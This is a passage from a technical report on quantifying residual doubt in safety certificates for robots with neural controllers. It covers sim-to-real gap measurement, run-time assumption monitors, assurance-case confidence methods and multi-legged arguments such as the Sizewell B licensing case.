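Engineers can also measure how far the model's predictions are from what the machine does, and add an error of that size to the model. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this for small wheeled robots at the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and for a four-legged robot. They drove a robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its next position and heading with the model's prediction. After N such trials, they took the largest error they had found as the gap. A new random trial will stay within this gap with probability at least 1 − q, and the confidence in that statement is

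1 − (1 − q)^N.

For the wheeled robots, 600 trials gave a gap of 0.198 (in a combined measure of position and heading), which covers 99.5% of trials with 95% confidence. A larger set of 2,400 trials was consistent with this result. For the four-legged robot, 100 trials gave a gap that covers 97% of trials with 95% confidence.

Akella and colleagues then simulated random obstacle courses, adding a random error of up to the measured gap at every step, and looked for controllers that succeeded at least 99% of the time. On the real machines, the chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged one. This is encouraging for a method that needed no tuning on hardware, but 40 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 7%.

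The gap covers the error in a single step, but missions on the obstacle courses could last up to 200 steps. If each step independently had a 0.5% chance of an error larger than the gap, 63% of 200-step missions would contain at least one such error. For no more than 1 mission in 1,000,000 to contain one, the per-step chance q would need to be about 5 in a billion, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 600 million trials.

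The confidence figure also applies only to the mix of positions and commands in the trials, and a controller that mostly turns sharply would produce a different mix. The surface also matters, since *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), an earlier study of a walking robot, found that the measured gap differs between environments. In the simulated courses, the added errors pointed in random directions, so they partly cancelled out. A real robot that always drifts left could stay within the gap at every step and still hit a wall as its errors add up.

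Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, let the gap depend on the robot's state and command, so the controller has to be cautious only where the model is poor. They compared a simple model of a wheeled robot with a detailed simulator that includes random effects such as sensor noise. In their earlier method, they had measured the gap as if the simulator always gave the same result for the same command. A controller designed that way collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point. In the new method, they simulated each sampled combination of state and command 1,000 times and bounded the gap between the model's prediction and the simulator's average result. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

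The accompanying guarantee is weaker than that result. It has a confidence of 95.95%, because the probabilities of six separate sampling errors add up to 4.05%, and it applies only to the average path. The average path can be safe even when individual runs are not. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right, their average goes down the middle. The comparison also extends only to the simulator, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume is close to reality. They leave measurements on real machines to future work, so an assessor still needs to include the difference between simulator and street in δ.

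### Checking the assumptions during a mission

Some assumptions hold on one mission and fail on the next, and the machine's sensor readings may show which ones hold. In confidence composition, a method developed by Ruchkin and colleagues, the engineer first verifies the controller under explicit assumptions. For each assumption, a program called a monitor then uses the sensor readings to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. A formula combines these estimates into one confidence that the guarantee applies at that moment.

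They tried the method on two simulated machines with neural controllers. One was an underpowered car that must reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, rocking back and forth in a valley to gain speed. The verification covered a hill of steepness 0.0025, but in about half the runs it was 0.0035. The other was an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. Some of its runs began outside the region where the verification had succeeded, and each run had a 33% chance that a fin would jam and limit how sharply the vehicle could turn.

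Each machine had two monitors. The state monitor keeps a large collection of possible states and weights each one by how well it fits the sensor readings. Its output is the share of the weight in the verified region. The model monitor tests whether the last few readings (six for the car, four for the vehicle) are consistent with the plant model. Such raw outputs are often too high or too low, so Ruchkin and colleagues calibrated them on recorded runs, adjusting them until an output of 80%, for example, meant that the assumption held about 80% of the time.

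The proof needs both assumptions, so their outputs can be multiplied if the assumptions fail independently. Outputs of 90% and 80% then give 72%. An assessor who knows nothing about how the failures are related can claim only 70%, because the 10% and 20% chances of failure might never overlap. An equally weighted average gives 85%, which is too high because the probability that both assumptions hold cannot exceed 80%.

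The table shows how well each method predicted whether the machine would stay safe. The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher output than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average difference between the output and the observed frequency of safety, in percentage points. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, fits the combining formula to data and needs recordings from both monitors at the same time.

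| Method | Car: ranking score | Car: calibration error | Vehicle: ranking score | Vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 28.5 | 0.80 | 11.1 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.67 | 24.1 | 0.66 | 23.9 |
| Product | 0.78 | 12.9 | 0.82 | 10.7 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 22.3 | 0.81 | 18.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 12.9 | 0.83 | 7.9 |

Combining the monitors helped on both machines, but more on the car than on the underwater vehicle. For safety, an output that is too high matters more than one that is too low. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that if the combined output does not overstate the probability that the assumptions hold, it does not overstate the probability of safety either, because the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold. In practice, the product of the monitors' outputs overstated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points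 in its worst range of outputs, on both machines. A more cautious calibration removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but made almost no difference for the car.

Calibration errors of around 10 points are tolerable in a warning system that signals a robot to stop, but they are far too large for measuring a doubt of 1%. The monitor's output also concerns the conditions of the present mission, while δ concerns P, which averages over all missions. Suppose reliable monitors show that the assumptions fail on 1 mission in 1,000. If the robot then stays safe only 6% of the time, as the underwater vehicle did when its assumptions failed, P is about 0.94 in 1,000, nearly a thousand times the certified bound. The assessor should conclude that the bound is false, rather than read the 1 in 1,000 as a doubt of 0.1%. A robot that stops whenever its monitors raise an alarm might still meet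 the bound, but only if the alarm comes in time and the monitors rarely miss a violation.

A long record without alarms reduces doubt about the monitored assumptions. But ruling out rare violations takes as many missions as ruling out equally rare collisions, and it requires a monitor that never misses a violation.

It is hard to check, while the machine is running, whether a monitor has missed anything. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop identified this lack of ground truth as the main limit on run-time monitoring (*Science of Safe AI*, 2025). The monitors of Ruchkin and colleagues rely on the machine's own sensor readings. If a camera places every kerb 30 cm too far away, the readings can agree perfectly with the plant model until the robot drives off the kerb. If the engineer did not list tram tracks among the unsafe states, the monitor will raise no alarm when the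 robot stops on them.

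## Putting a number on the remaining doubt

In the running example, the assessor states a doubt, δ, of 1% without justifying it. A regulator may reasonably ask why it is not 0.1% or 10%, because the overall bound, (1 − δ)ε + δu, rises almost in proportion to δ. To support a value, the assessor can look at how earlier proofs fared outside their models, ask experts, or calculate δ from the separate parts of the safety argument.

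### Proofs that failed outside the model

In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov and colleagues tested verified neural controllers on a real F1/10, a car used for research on autonomous racing. It steers by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The researchers trained several networks by trial and error in simulation, proved them safe in the simulated environment, and then ran them in a similar real one.

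The car drove safely in roughly 90% of runs when all reflective surfaces were covered, and crashed more often when they were uncovered. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that the car registers reflected laser beams as gaps in its surroundings. The crashes in the covered environment also came from LiDAR faults. Ivanov and colleagues identified the fault patterns and reproduced the unsafe behaviour in simulation, but they could not train a controller that coped with the faults and still had no valid certificate for the real track.

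Ordinary verified software has failed in a similar way. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code.

The checking program can also be wrong. Jia and Rinard showed that some neural network verifiers ignore rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and found inputs that broke guarantees a verifier had supposedly proved. A program that checks the certificate function V has the same weakness if V falls by less than the program's rounding error.

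### Why these failures give no base rate

To calculate a base rate for δ, someone would need a representative set of similar certificates and to know whether P exceeds ε for each one.

The racing car experiments involved several networks, but these shared a sensor and a track and all performed similarly, so for estimating δ they are closer to one case than to several. Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three systems of their choice, and counted bugs rather than false bounds. Jia and Rinard searched for inputs that would defeat a verifier, which shows that such inputs exist but not how often a machine would meet them.

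Successful trials are weak evidence that P is very small. Even if P were 1 in 1,000, the wheeled robots of Akella and colleagues would have had a 96% chance of completing their 40 runs without a failure. Hardware studies of this size can reveal that a bound is badly wrong, but they cannot confirm a bound of 1 in 1,000,000.

Estimating the remaining doubt directly would take a very large number of missions. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of similar certificates have false bounds, an engineer would need 299 certificates whose bounds all hold. Checking each bound, also with 95% confidence, takes about 3 million failure-free missions, so checking all 299 would take nearly 900 million.

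The failures still give an assessor reason to assign a good share of the doubt to sensors, unverified code and checking programs. They also make a very small δ hard to defend. An assessor who claims a δ of 1 in 10,000 should be able to explain why this certificate is so much more trustworthy than the racing car's.

### Asking an expert for one number

Without a base rate, δ has to come from judgment. Few experts could specify a complete prior for P, because they would have to say how much belief they place between 1 and 2 in a million, between 2 and 3 in a million, and so on. A standard distribution chosen for convenience would add beliefs that the experts don't hold.

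The alternative is to ask for a single point on the curve, such as the probability that this robot fails more often than once in 1,000,000 missions. The answer doesn't specify how the belief is spread on either side of that rate. An expert could also start from a confidence level and name the failure rate it supports. With a certificate, asking about the doubt is more natural because the proof has already fixed ε.

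The expert can break the question down further. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend comparing how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose an expert begins with 5% doubt about the delivery robot's bound, and the plant model then passes a validation test on real streets. The expert thinks a model with a true bound would pass 95% of the time. If a model with a false bound would pass only 20% of the time, the doubt falls to

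(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.95),

or 1.1%. But if the likeliest errors are rare events such as wet leaves on a steep ramp, a bad model might pass 90% of the time, and the doubt would fall only to 4.7%. The expert now has to supply three judgments instead of one, but a reviewer can challenge each of them separately.

A well-calibrated expert is right about 99% of the claims held with 99% confidence. Even careful specialists seem to fall short of this. In 1986 Henrion and Fischhoff compared historical measurements of physical constants with later, better values, and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. The value recommended for the speed of light in 1941 was too low by about four times its stated error. These physicists worked in a mature field with good instruments and still overlooked sources of error. An assessor of a plant model faces the same difficulty.

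However, a record of physical measurements is not enough to determine how much to correct a particular engineer's 1%. Testing that engineer is also difficult. Someone who always states a doubt of 1% but is wrong 3% of the time has a 22% chance of being right in all of the first 50 cases. And for a bound of 1 in 1,000,000, the engineer may never find out which cases were right.

### The case against calculated confidence

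Companies often present the evidence that a critical system is safe as a safety case, also called an assurance case. This is a structured argument in which evidence supports small claims, and these support a main claim such as "the system is safe". Many researchers have proposed ways to assign a confidence to each piece of evidence and calculate the resulting confidence in the main claim. In principle, such a calculation could supply δ.

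Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques and found that nine give implausible answers in some cases. They had no worked example suitable for building such a case for the other three.

One counterexample concerns a technique that scores each piece of evidence for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, with the three scores adding up to 1. The system has 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, formal verification results have a sufficiency of 0.8. For the last, a fault tree analysis (a study of how component failures could combine) has a sufficiency of 0.7 and testing has 0.5, which the technique combines into 0.815. It then averages over all the hazards with equal weights, as its inventors did in their own example, and gives the main claim a sufficiency of 0.801.

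Now suppose that the verification of one hazard goes badly, and its evidence scores 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.9 for insufficiency. The average becomes

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765.

The inventors rejected an argument when its uncertainty was very high relative to its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the argument passes, although the evidence indicates that one hazard is still present. If any one hazard can cause an accident, the confidence that all 21 hazards are under control cannot exceed the confidence for the worst of them, which is 5%, or 10% if all its uncertainty turns out favourably.

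Another counterexample uses a technique based on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

They also found little evidence that any technique gives accurate results. Most proposals relied on an example with a plausible answer. One included an experiment in which 31 master's students rated the strength of conclusions on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same conclusion from the same premises twice, the ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. Another proposal included a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed, after a presentation, that the method would lead to more accurate assessments, but their opinion does not show that it would.

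The inputs, such as how strongly a clean test report supports a given claim, also lack a trustworthy source. Graydon and Holloway worry that people will trust a precise figure more than a verbal judgment with equally little support. They suggest testing whether different analysts get similar results, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system give similar confidence, and whether systems with higher confidence have fewer accidents. Agreement between analysts would not be enough, because a technique that always yields "medium" would also produce it.

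Practitioners have similar reservations. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people, recruited through the researchers' professional networks, who had worked on real assurance cases. The most common methods were peer review, checklists and deliberately searching for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. The participants preferred qualitative methods and described barriers including extra work, poor guidance, subjective results and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted.

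These objections are strong against a regulator who accepts a system because a formula produced 99%, but weaker against stating δ at all. Verbal judgments can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. Their example of misleading numbers is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. A regulator who accepts the certified bound as the real failure rate, without mentioning doubt, has in effect set δ to zero, which is harder to defend than 1%.

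### Confidence in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and judging assurance cases. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that the main claim follows from the smaller claims and each of those is justified. They also search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and either resolve them or accept them as residual doubts with negligible risk. They assign confidence to the evidence only after these steps, then use it to calculate confidence in the main claim.

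The formula at each step depends on how the subclaims support the larger claim. The table uses an example from Bloomfield and Rushby with three subclaims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the subclaims support the larger claim | Calculation | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their dependence is unknown | 100% minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61.2% |
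| All must be true, and each builds on the ones before | Product of conditional confidences (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76.1% |
| Each deals with a separate, equal share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
| One deals with everything that the others deal with | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim by different means, with independent doubts | 100% minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

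The doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45% for almost the same inputs, so choosing the right row can matter far more than whether an expert says 85% or 90%.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the first two calculations for general use, because both give very low confidence in any large argument, whatever its structure. But they accept multiplication where every subclaim is needed. Their example is a claim that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week. Developers must detect an attack (48% confidence), revise the safety case (81%) and take the system offline (56%). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so multiplying them is exactly right and gives about 22%.

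A neural certificate also depends on all its assumptions being true. Suppose the assessor has 1% doubt about each of the seven listed in the previous section. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that at least one fails is 6.8%. If nothing is known about their dependence, it can be anywhere from 1%, when they all fail together, to 7%, when no two fail together. Averaging the seven doubts would give 1%, the most optimistic figure in that range. To keep the total to 1% without assuming anything about dependence, the assessor's doubt must average no more than about 0.14% per assumption. The resulting δ may still be too high, because a false assumption does not always push P above ε, but it will not be too low if the seven doubts are right and the list is complete.

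The method treats completeness, the claim that the seven assumptions are the only ones, as a sideclaim, which is a condition that a step in the reasoning needs. The assessor multiplies the 93% by the confidence in this sideclaim, so 99% confidence in completeness reduces it to about 92%. The calculation doesn't help the assessor choose the 99%, which has to cover every assumption that nobody thought of.

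Bloomfield and Rushby use this structure to answer the counterexamples. An argument with strong evidence that a hazard remains would fail the logical check, so nobody would calculate confidence in it. For the incomplete list of hazards, they multiply 90% confidence in the subclaims by the confidence that the list is complete. If that second confidence is 99.9%, the result is 89.9%, and if it is 0.1%, the result is below 0.1%.

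The first answer deals only with evidence bad enough to fail the logical check. Suppose an assessor has 99% confidence that each of 19 hazards is under control and 90% for the twentieth. The assessor could reasonably judge all 20 claims true, and the equal-weight average is 98.6%, but the confidence that all 20 hazards are under control cannot exceed 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to help assessors notice weaker subclaims like this one, but that requires someone to look at the individual figures as well as the total. Adding the doubts is a safer way to estimate δ than averaging the confidences.

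They also discuss the objection that the average depends on how finely analysts divide an argument. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because ten parts of a test campaign would each deserve less confidence than the whole campaign. That reply is fair for tests, but if an analyst divides one hazard into ten, there may be no reason to lower the confidence in each. The remedy is to give the ten parts the combined weight of the original hazard, which brings the average back to 72.5%.

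Much of the method depends on judgment. Assessors choose the confidence in the evidence, the row of the table and the weights, and they may adjust the result of any step. They also decide how many minor doubts are acceptable in an argument. For example, they might accept ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program but not a hundred. For complicated dependence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a purpose-built Bayesian network. They say that the probabilities in their own example were "plucked from the air", and that exploring how the quantities affect one another can matter more than the values.

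They therefore present the numbers as a supplement to logical review, useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth gathering. This use is more modest than the one Graydon and Holloway attacked. But Bloomfield and Rushby offer no experiment or accident record to show that claims assessed at 99% are true 99% of the time, so the demand for validation remains unmet.

### Separating disbelief from ignorance

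A doubt of 10% can mean that there is some evidence against a claim, or that there is little evidence either way. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases using subjective logic, in which an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1. The method is compositional, meaning that the opinion on each claim follows from the opinions on its parts and the links between them, so a program could in principle work through the whole argument.

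Opinions can come from counts. With r cases in favour of a claim and s against it, the usual rule is

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The assessor gets a single probability by adding a share of the uncertainty, normally half, to the belief. Ten successes out of ten then give 11/12, the same figure that Littlewood and Strigini reached for a development method with that record. Reducing the doubt to 1% would take 98 similar certificates, all with true bounds, and nobody has such a collection.

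Every link in the argument needs two further opinions on how credible its conclusion is, one for when the premise is true and one for when it is false. Herd and colleagues give each link in their example a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when the premise is true, and complete disbelief when it is false. With perfect evidence at the bottom of the argument, the main claim has a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14. With more realistic evidence, it has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even with perfect evidence, the 0.05 on the links therefore leaves a doubt of up to 14%, depending on how the assessor divides the uncertainty between belief and disbelief. To justify a δ of 1% in this way, an assessor would need much stronger links as well as good evidence.

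This method handles the example of the 21 hazards better than averaging does. Herd and colleagues treat a claim that needs all its subclaims as a logical "and", so a disbelief of 0.9 in one hazard's control produces a disbelief of at least 0.9 in the main claim. The calculation itself gives this result, whereas Assurance 2.0 relies on the earlier logical check. Bloomfield and Rushby are sceptical of such calculi in general. They accept that belief and disbelief may be useful for judging individual pieces of evidence, but think these measures poorly represent the reasoning built on that evidence.

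Dependence is a problem for both methods. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that some of their main rules assume independent sources, which is often false in practice, for example when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. The same problem would arise if the delivery robot's controller and its emergency brake shared a friction figure. The number of opinions to collect also grows with the size of the argument, and Herd and colleagues leave open how to obtain them. They illustrate the method with a small constructed argument, so whether its results match reality is as uncertain as it was for the earlier techniques.

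### When the assessor will state only a range

An assessor may be willing to say only that δ lies between 0.5% and 5%. With ε = 1 in 1,000,000 and u = 1 in 1,000, the overall bound then runs from 6 to 51 in a million. If the assessor must give one figure that holds across the whole range, it is 51 in a million, because the bound rises with δ.

For a decision, the range may be narrow enough already. If the regulator allows a failure probability of at most R per mission, the largest acceptable doubt is

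(R − ε) / (u − ε).

For R = 1 in 10,000, the largest acceptable doubt is 9.9%, so the robot passes for every δ between 0.5% and 5%. With the same requirement and u = 1, the largest acceptable doubt falls to about 0.01%, and the robot fails for every δ in that range. A more precise δ would not change the decision in either case.

If R is 20 in a million and u is 1 in 1,000, the limit is 1.9%, which is inside the range. The assessor then only has to decide whether the doubt is above or below that limit. If that is still unclear, comparing the doubt about each assumption shows where more evidence would help most. For example, an assessor with 0.1% doubt about the software and up to 3% about the camera should test the camera first.

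Some of the range may come from not knowing how the assumptions depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest doing "what if" calculations under different kinds of dependence, and investigating further only if the result matters. With 1% doubt about each of the seven assumptions, the overall bound runs from 11 in a million if they all fail together to 71 in a million if no two ever fail together. Evidence that they tend to fail together would therefore reduce δ. But it could also increase u, because a robot with weak motors and a dazzled camera is more dangerous than a robot with only one of these problems.

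A range for δ can also come from disagreement among experts. Suppose three experts put δ at 0.5%, 1% and 5%, and the assessor trusts them equally. The probability of failure on the next mission depends on the average of their doubts, 2.2%, which gives an overall bound of about 23 in a million. Using the middle expert's 1% would give 11 in a million, but would ignore the size of the third expert's doubt. If the regulator wants a bound that all three experts would accept, the assessor has to use 5%.

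## Multi-legged arguments: adding evidence that rests on other assumptions

If most of the doubt is about the plant model, further work on the proof will not lower δ much, whether the experts put it at 0.5% or 5%. The assessor needs evidence that would still count if the plant model were wrong. In safety engineering, a leg is a body of evidence that can support a claim by itself, and a multi-legged argument has two or more legs for the same claim.

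Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe a leg as a claim, some evidence, and the assumptions under which the evidence supports the claim. They give two examples for the software in a protection system:

| | Testing leg | Proof leg |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The pfd is below 1 in 1,000 | The software contains no faults |
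| Evidence | About 4,600 demands without a failure | A proof that the program meets its formal specification |
| Assumptions | The test demands are independent and have the same mix as real ones | The formal specification captures what the engineers wanted |
| Confidence if the assumptions hold | 99% | 100% |

The testing leg can mislead if its assumptions are false. Even if they are true, a bad system may have passed the tests by luck. The proof leg, provided the proof is correct, can mislead only if its assumptions are false.

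Engineers also pair legs in other ways. One leg may concern how carefully the developers worked, and the other the finished product. A simple second leg may cover known weak points in a complicated first one. Sometimes two teams analyse the same evidence without communicating. British defence and aviation standards recommended diverse arguments before anyone had a theory of how much confidence an extra leg adds. Bloomfield and Littlewood began to develop such a theory in a 2003 conference paper and this revision of it.

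### Sizewell B

The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station relied on a two-legged argument. The station has two systems that can shut down the reactor, a primary one run by software and a simpler secondary one without computers. In 1991 a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectors would not allow the primary system's software to operate until the station's operator had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard's *Sizewell B*). One leg was the quality of the development process, and the other was a direct examination of the finished software, including static analysis, in which engineers study the code without running it.

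Bishop and colleagues recount that the regulators accepted a pfd of 1 in 1,000, instead of the original 1 in 10,000, after an extensive review of the whole station's safety case. The review showed that the weaker figure was enough for the primary system, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for the secondary system.

This retreat raised confidence by weakening the claim, without any new evidence about the software. Some testing was already planned, and *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme for the second half of 1992 on a representative set of the equipment. But the large statistical test came only after licensing. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the final version of the software went through 5,000 simulated demands, enough to support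 a claim of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence.

A protection system is well suited to this kind of test. It normally resets after each shutdown, so one test does not affect the next, and a failure is easy to detect because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. However, the testing leg also depended on a model of the station, because the emergencies were simulated.

An official study group chaired by Littlewood reviewed the use of such systems after the licensing. Its report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), recommended that regulatory guidance formally recognise the importance of the level of confidence in a risk assessment. Someone in the group suggested a principle of "as confident as reasonably practicable", to accompany the British rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted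 the principle by 2011, when Bishop and colleagues described it.

Two legs are now standard in the British nuclear industry. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to its inspectors, calls them "production excellence" and "independent confidence building". A stronger case on one leg may reduce what inspectors ask of the other, but both must be sound. The second leg needs a team independent of the supplier, preferably using different methods. If that team finds many faults, the operator must correct them and re-examine the whole production process, because the faults also cast doubt on the first leg. EDF Energy (2024), which runs nuclear power stations in Britain, has a similar framework, including the independence of the two legs, for off-the-shelf devices that contain software.

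ONR considers a pfd of 1 in 10,000, the original Sizewell B target, to be the best that anyone can justify for a single computer-based system with current techniques. Showing this with 99% confidence by testing takes about 46,000 demands without a failure.

### How much confidence a second leg adds

For a testing leg, let a be the probability that the claim is false even though the assumptions hold and the tests went well. Let b be the probability that the assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood pessimistically count the claim as false whenever its assumptions are. The doubt about the claim is then at most

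a(1 − b) + b.

If a and b are both 10%, the doubt is 19% and the confidence is 81%. More tests would reduce a, but even unlimited testing could not bring the doubt below b.

Now add a second testing leg with different assumptions and the same values of a and b. Let r be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. If at least one set is true, the doubt is at most a, on the cautious view that two sound legs are no better than one. If both sets are false, the claim again counts as false. The total doubt is at most

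a(1 − r) + r.

With r at 5% the confidence rises from 81% to 85.5%, and with r at 1% it rises to 89.1%. (Bloomfield and Littlewood first derive this formula for assumptions that can never all be true together. That case is incompatible with doubts of 10%, which mean that both sets are true at least 80% of the time, but the derivation above does not need it.)

Replacing one of the testing legs with a proof leg helps much more. If the proof's assumptions are true, the claim is certain, and if they are false, the assessor still has the testing leg. Let c be the probability that the proof's assumptions are false. The probability that they are false while the tests' assumptions are true is c − r, so the doubt is at most

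a(c − r) + r.

If a, b and c are all 10% and the two sets of assumptions are independent, r is 1% and the doubt is 1.9%. The confidence is 98.1%, compared with 90% from the proof alone and 81% from testing alone. The table shows how these results depend on r.

| Probability that both sets of assumptions are false (r) | Confidence from two testing legs | Confidence from a proof leg and a testing leg |
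|---|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% | 90% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 1% (independent) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% | 99% |

Confidence from two testing legs cannot exceed 90% here under the cautious assumption that two sound legs are no better than one. Bloomfield and Littlewood also try the opposite extreme, in which two sound testing legs make the claim certain. This view, which they call "perhaps unrealistically optimistic", gives 97.2% confidence if the legs' assumptions are independent.

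In practice, r is likely to be higher than independence would suggest. Engineers who discover that their tests did not represent real use have reason to wonder whether they misunderstood the system in other ways, including in the formal specification. Bloomfield and Littlewood add that physicists were overconfident about physical constants even though they belonged to a worldwide community that repeated and reviewed one another's experiments.

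An engineer who understands the weak points of the first leg may be able to design a second one that avoids them, which would reduce r below its value for independent legs. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect that the second leg would have to assume less and would therefore need more evidence to reach the same confidence.

### A neural certificate as the proof leg

A certificate with a bound of 1 in 1,000,000 can serve as a proof leg for the claim that P is at most ε, even though it does not show that the controller has no faults. If everything the certificate assumes about the robot and its surroundings is true, the claim is certain. Gusts and other disturbances are random, but P already includes their effect, so they add no doubt about the claim. The formula for a proof leg therefore applies unchanged. The doubt c is δ or somewhat more, since a false assumption does not always push P above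 ε.

A failure during testing disproves a claim that the software has no faults, leaving only the testing leg. According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, one failure and 6,635 successful demands still support a pfd of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. A failure does not disprove a claim that P is at most 1 in 1,000,000, but it can make that claim hard to believe. Suppose the delivery robot fails once in 1,000 missions, and that P would be 1 in 1,000 if the certified bound were false. The probability of exactly one failure is 37% if the bound is false and at most 0.1% if it is true. Bayes' rule then raises the doubt about the bound from 1% to about 79%.

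Both legs must also support the same claim. If the robot completes 4,602 real missions without a failure, the tests alone give less than 0.5% confidence that P is at most 1 in 1,000,000. For that claim a is above 99.5%, and the testing leg adds almost nothing. But the same missions give 99% confidence that P is at most 1 in 1,000, and the certificate supports this weaker claim as well. With 1% doubt about each leg's assumptions, and the assumptions independent, the doubt about the weaker claim is at most

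0.01 × 0.99% + 0.01%,

or about 0.02%.

The assessor can use this as a backup claim. P is above 1 in 1,000,000 with a probability of at most 1%, and above 1 in 1,000 with a probability of at most 0.02%. Taking the worst value of P in each range, the probability of failure on the next mission is at most

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0098 × 0.001 + 0.0002 × 1,

or about 2 in 10,000. The certificate alone gave 1 in 100.

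### When evidence changes the doubt about assumptions

These formulas keep the doubts about the assumptions fixed, whatever the evidence shows. But a system may pass every test because it is safe or because the tests can't detect its failures. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian network to allow for both explanations. In its example, a verification leg and a testing leg support the claim that a protection system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000.

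In the network, a correct specification makes a low pfd more likely. It may also make a correct test oracle more likely, since one misunderstanding can cause errors in both. The verification result depends on the pfd and the specification, and the test results depend on the pfd and the oracle. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that every system passes verification against an incorrect specification and that an incorrect oracle never reports a failure.

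In one of their examples, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct. The system has a 50% chance of being perfect if the specification is correct and 20% if it is not. Imperfect systems have an average pfd of 1 in 1,000. Verification against a correct specification passes 90% of perfect systems and 10% of imperfect ones. Before any evidence, the doubt about the claim is 21%. The table shows the doubt remaining after a successful verification, after 4,602 demands without a failure, and after both. Littlewood and Wright report the doubts in the middle row as 0.12, 0.074 and 0.062, and the other rows follow from their formula.

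| Probability that the specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt after verification alone | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 12% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 20% (always wrong together) | 12% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

In the middle row, adding verification to the tests cuts the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%. Multiplying the two single-leg doubts, as if the legs were independent, would give 0.9%, about a seventh of the correct figure. The benefit was larger with different settings, where each leg alone left 12% doubt and the two together left 4.5%.

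The link between the specification and the oracle matters much more when verification never makes a mistake against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright again gave the specification a 20% chance of being wrong. After both legs succeeded, the remaining doubt was 0.022% if the oracle was always right when the specification was wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle was always wrong when the specification was. The doubt was about 450 times greater in the second case, with the same two successful results, solely because the assumptions failed together.

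### How a successful second leg can lower confidence

In the last row of the table, a successful verification raises the doubt from 8.8% to 10.4%. The specification and the oracle are either both right or both wrong, and the calculation has three steps:

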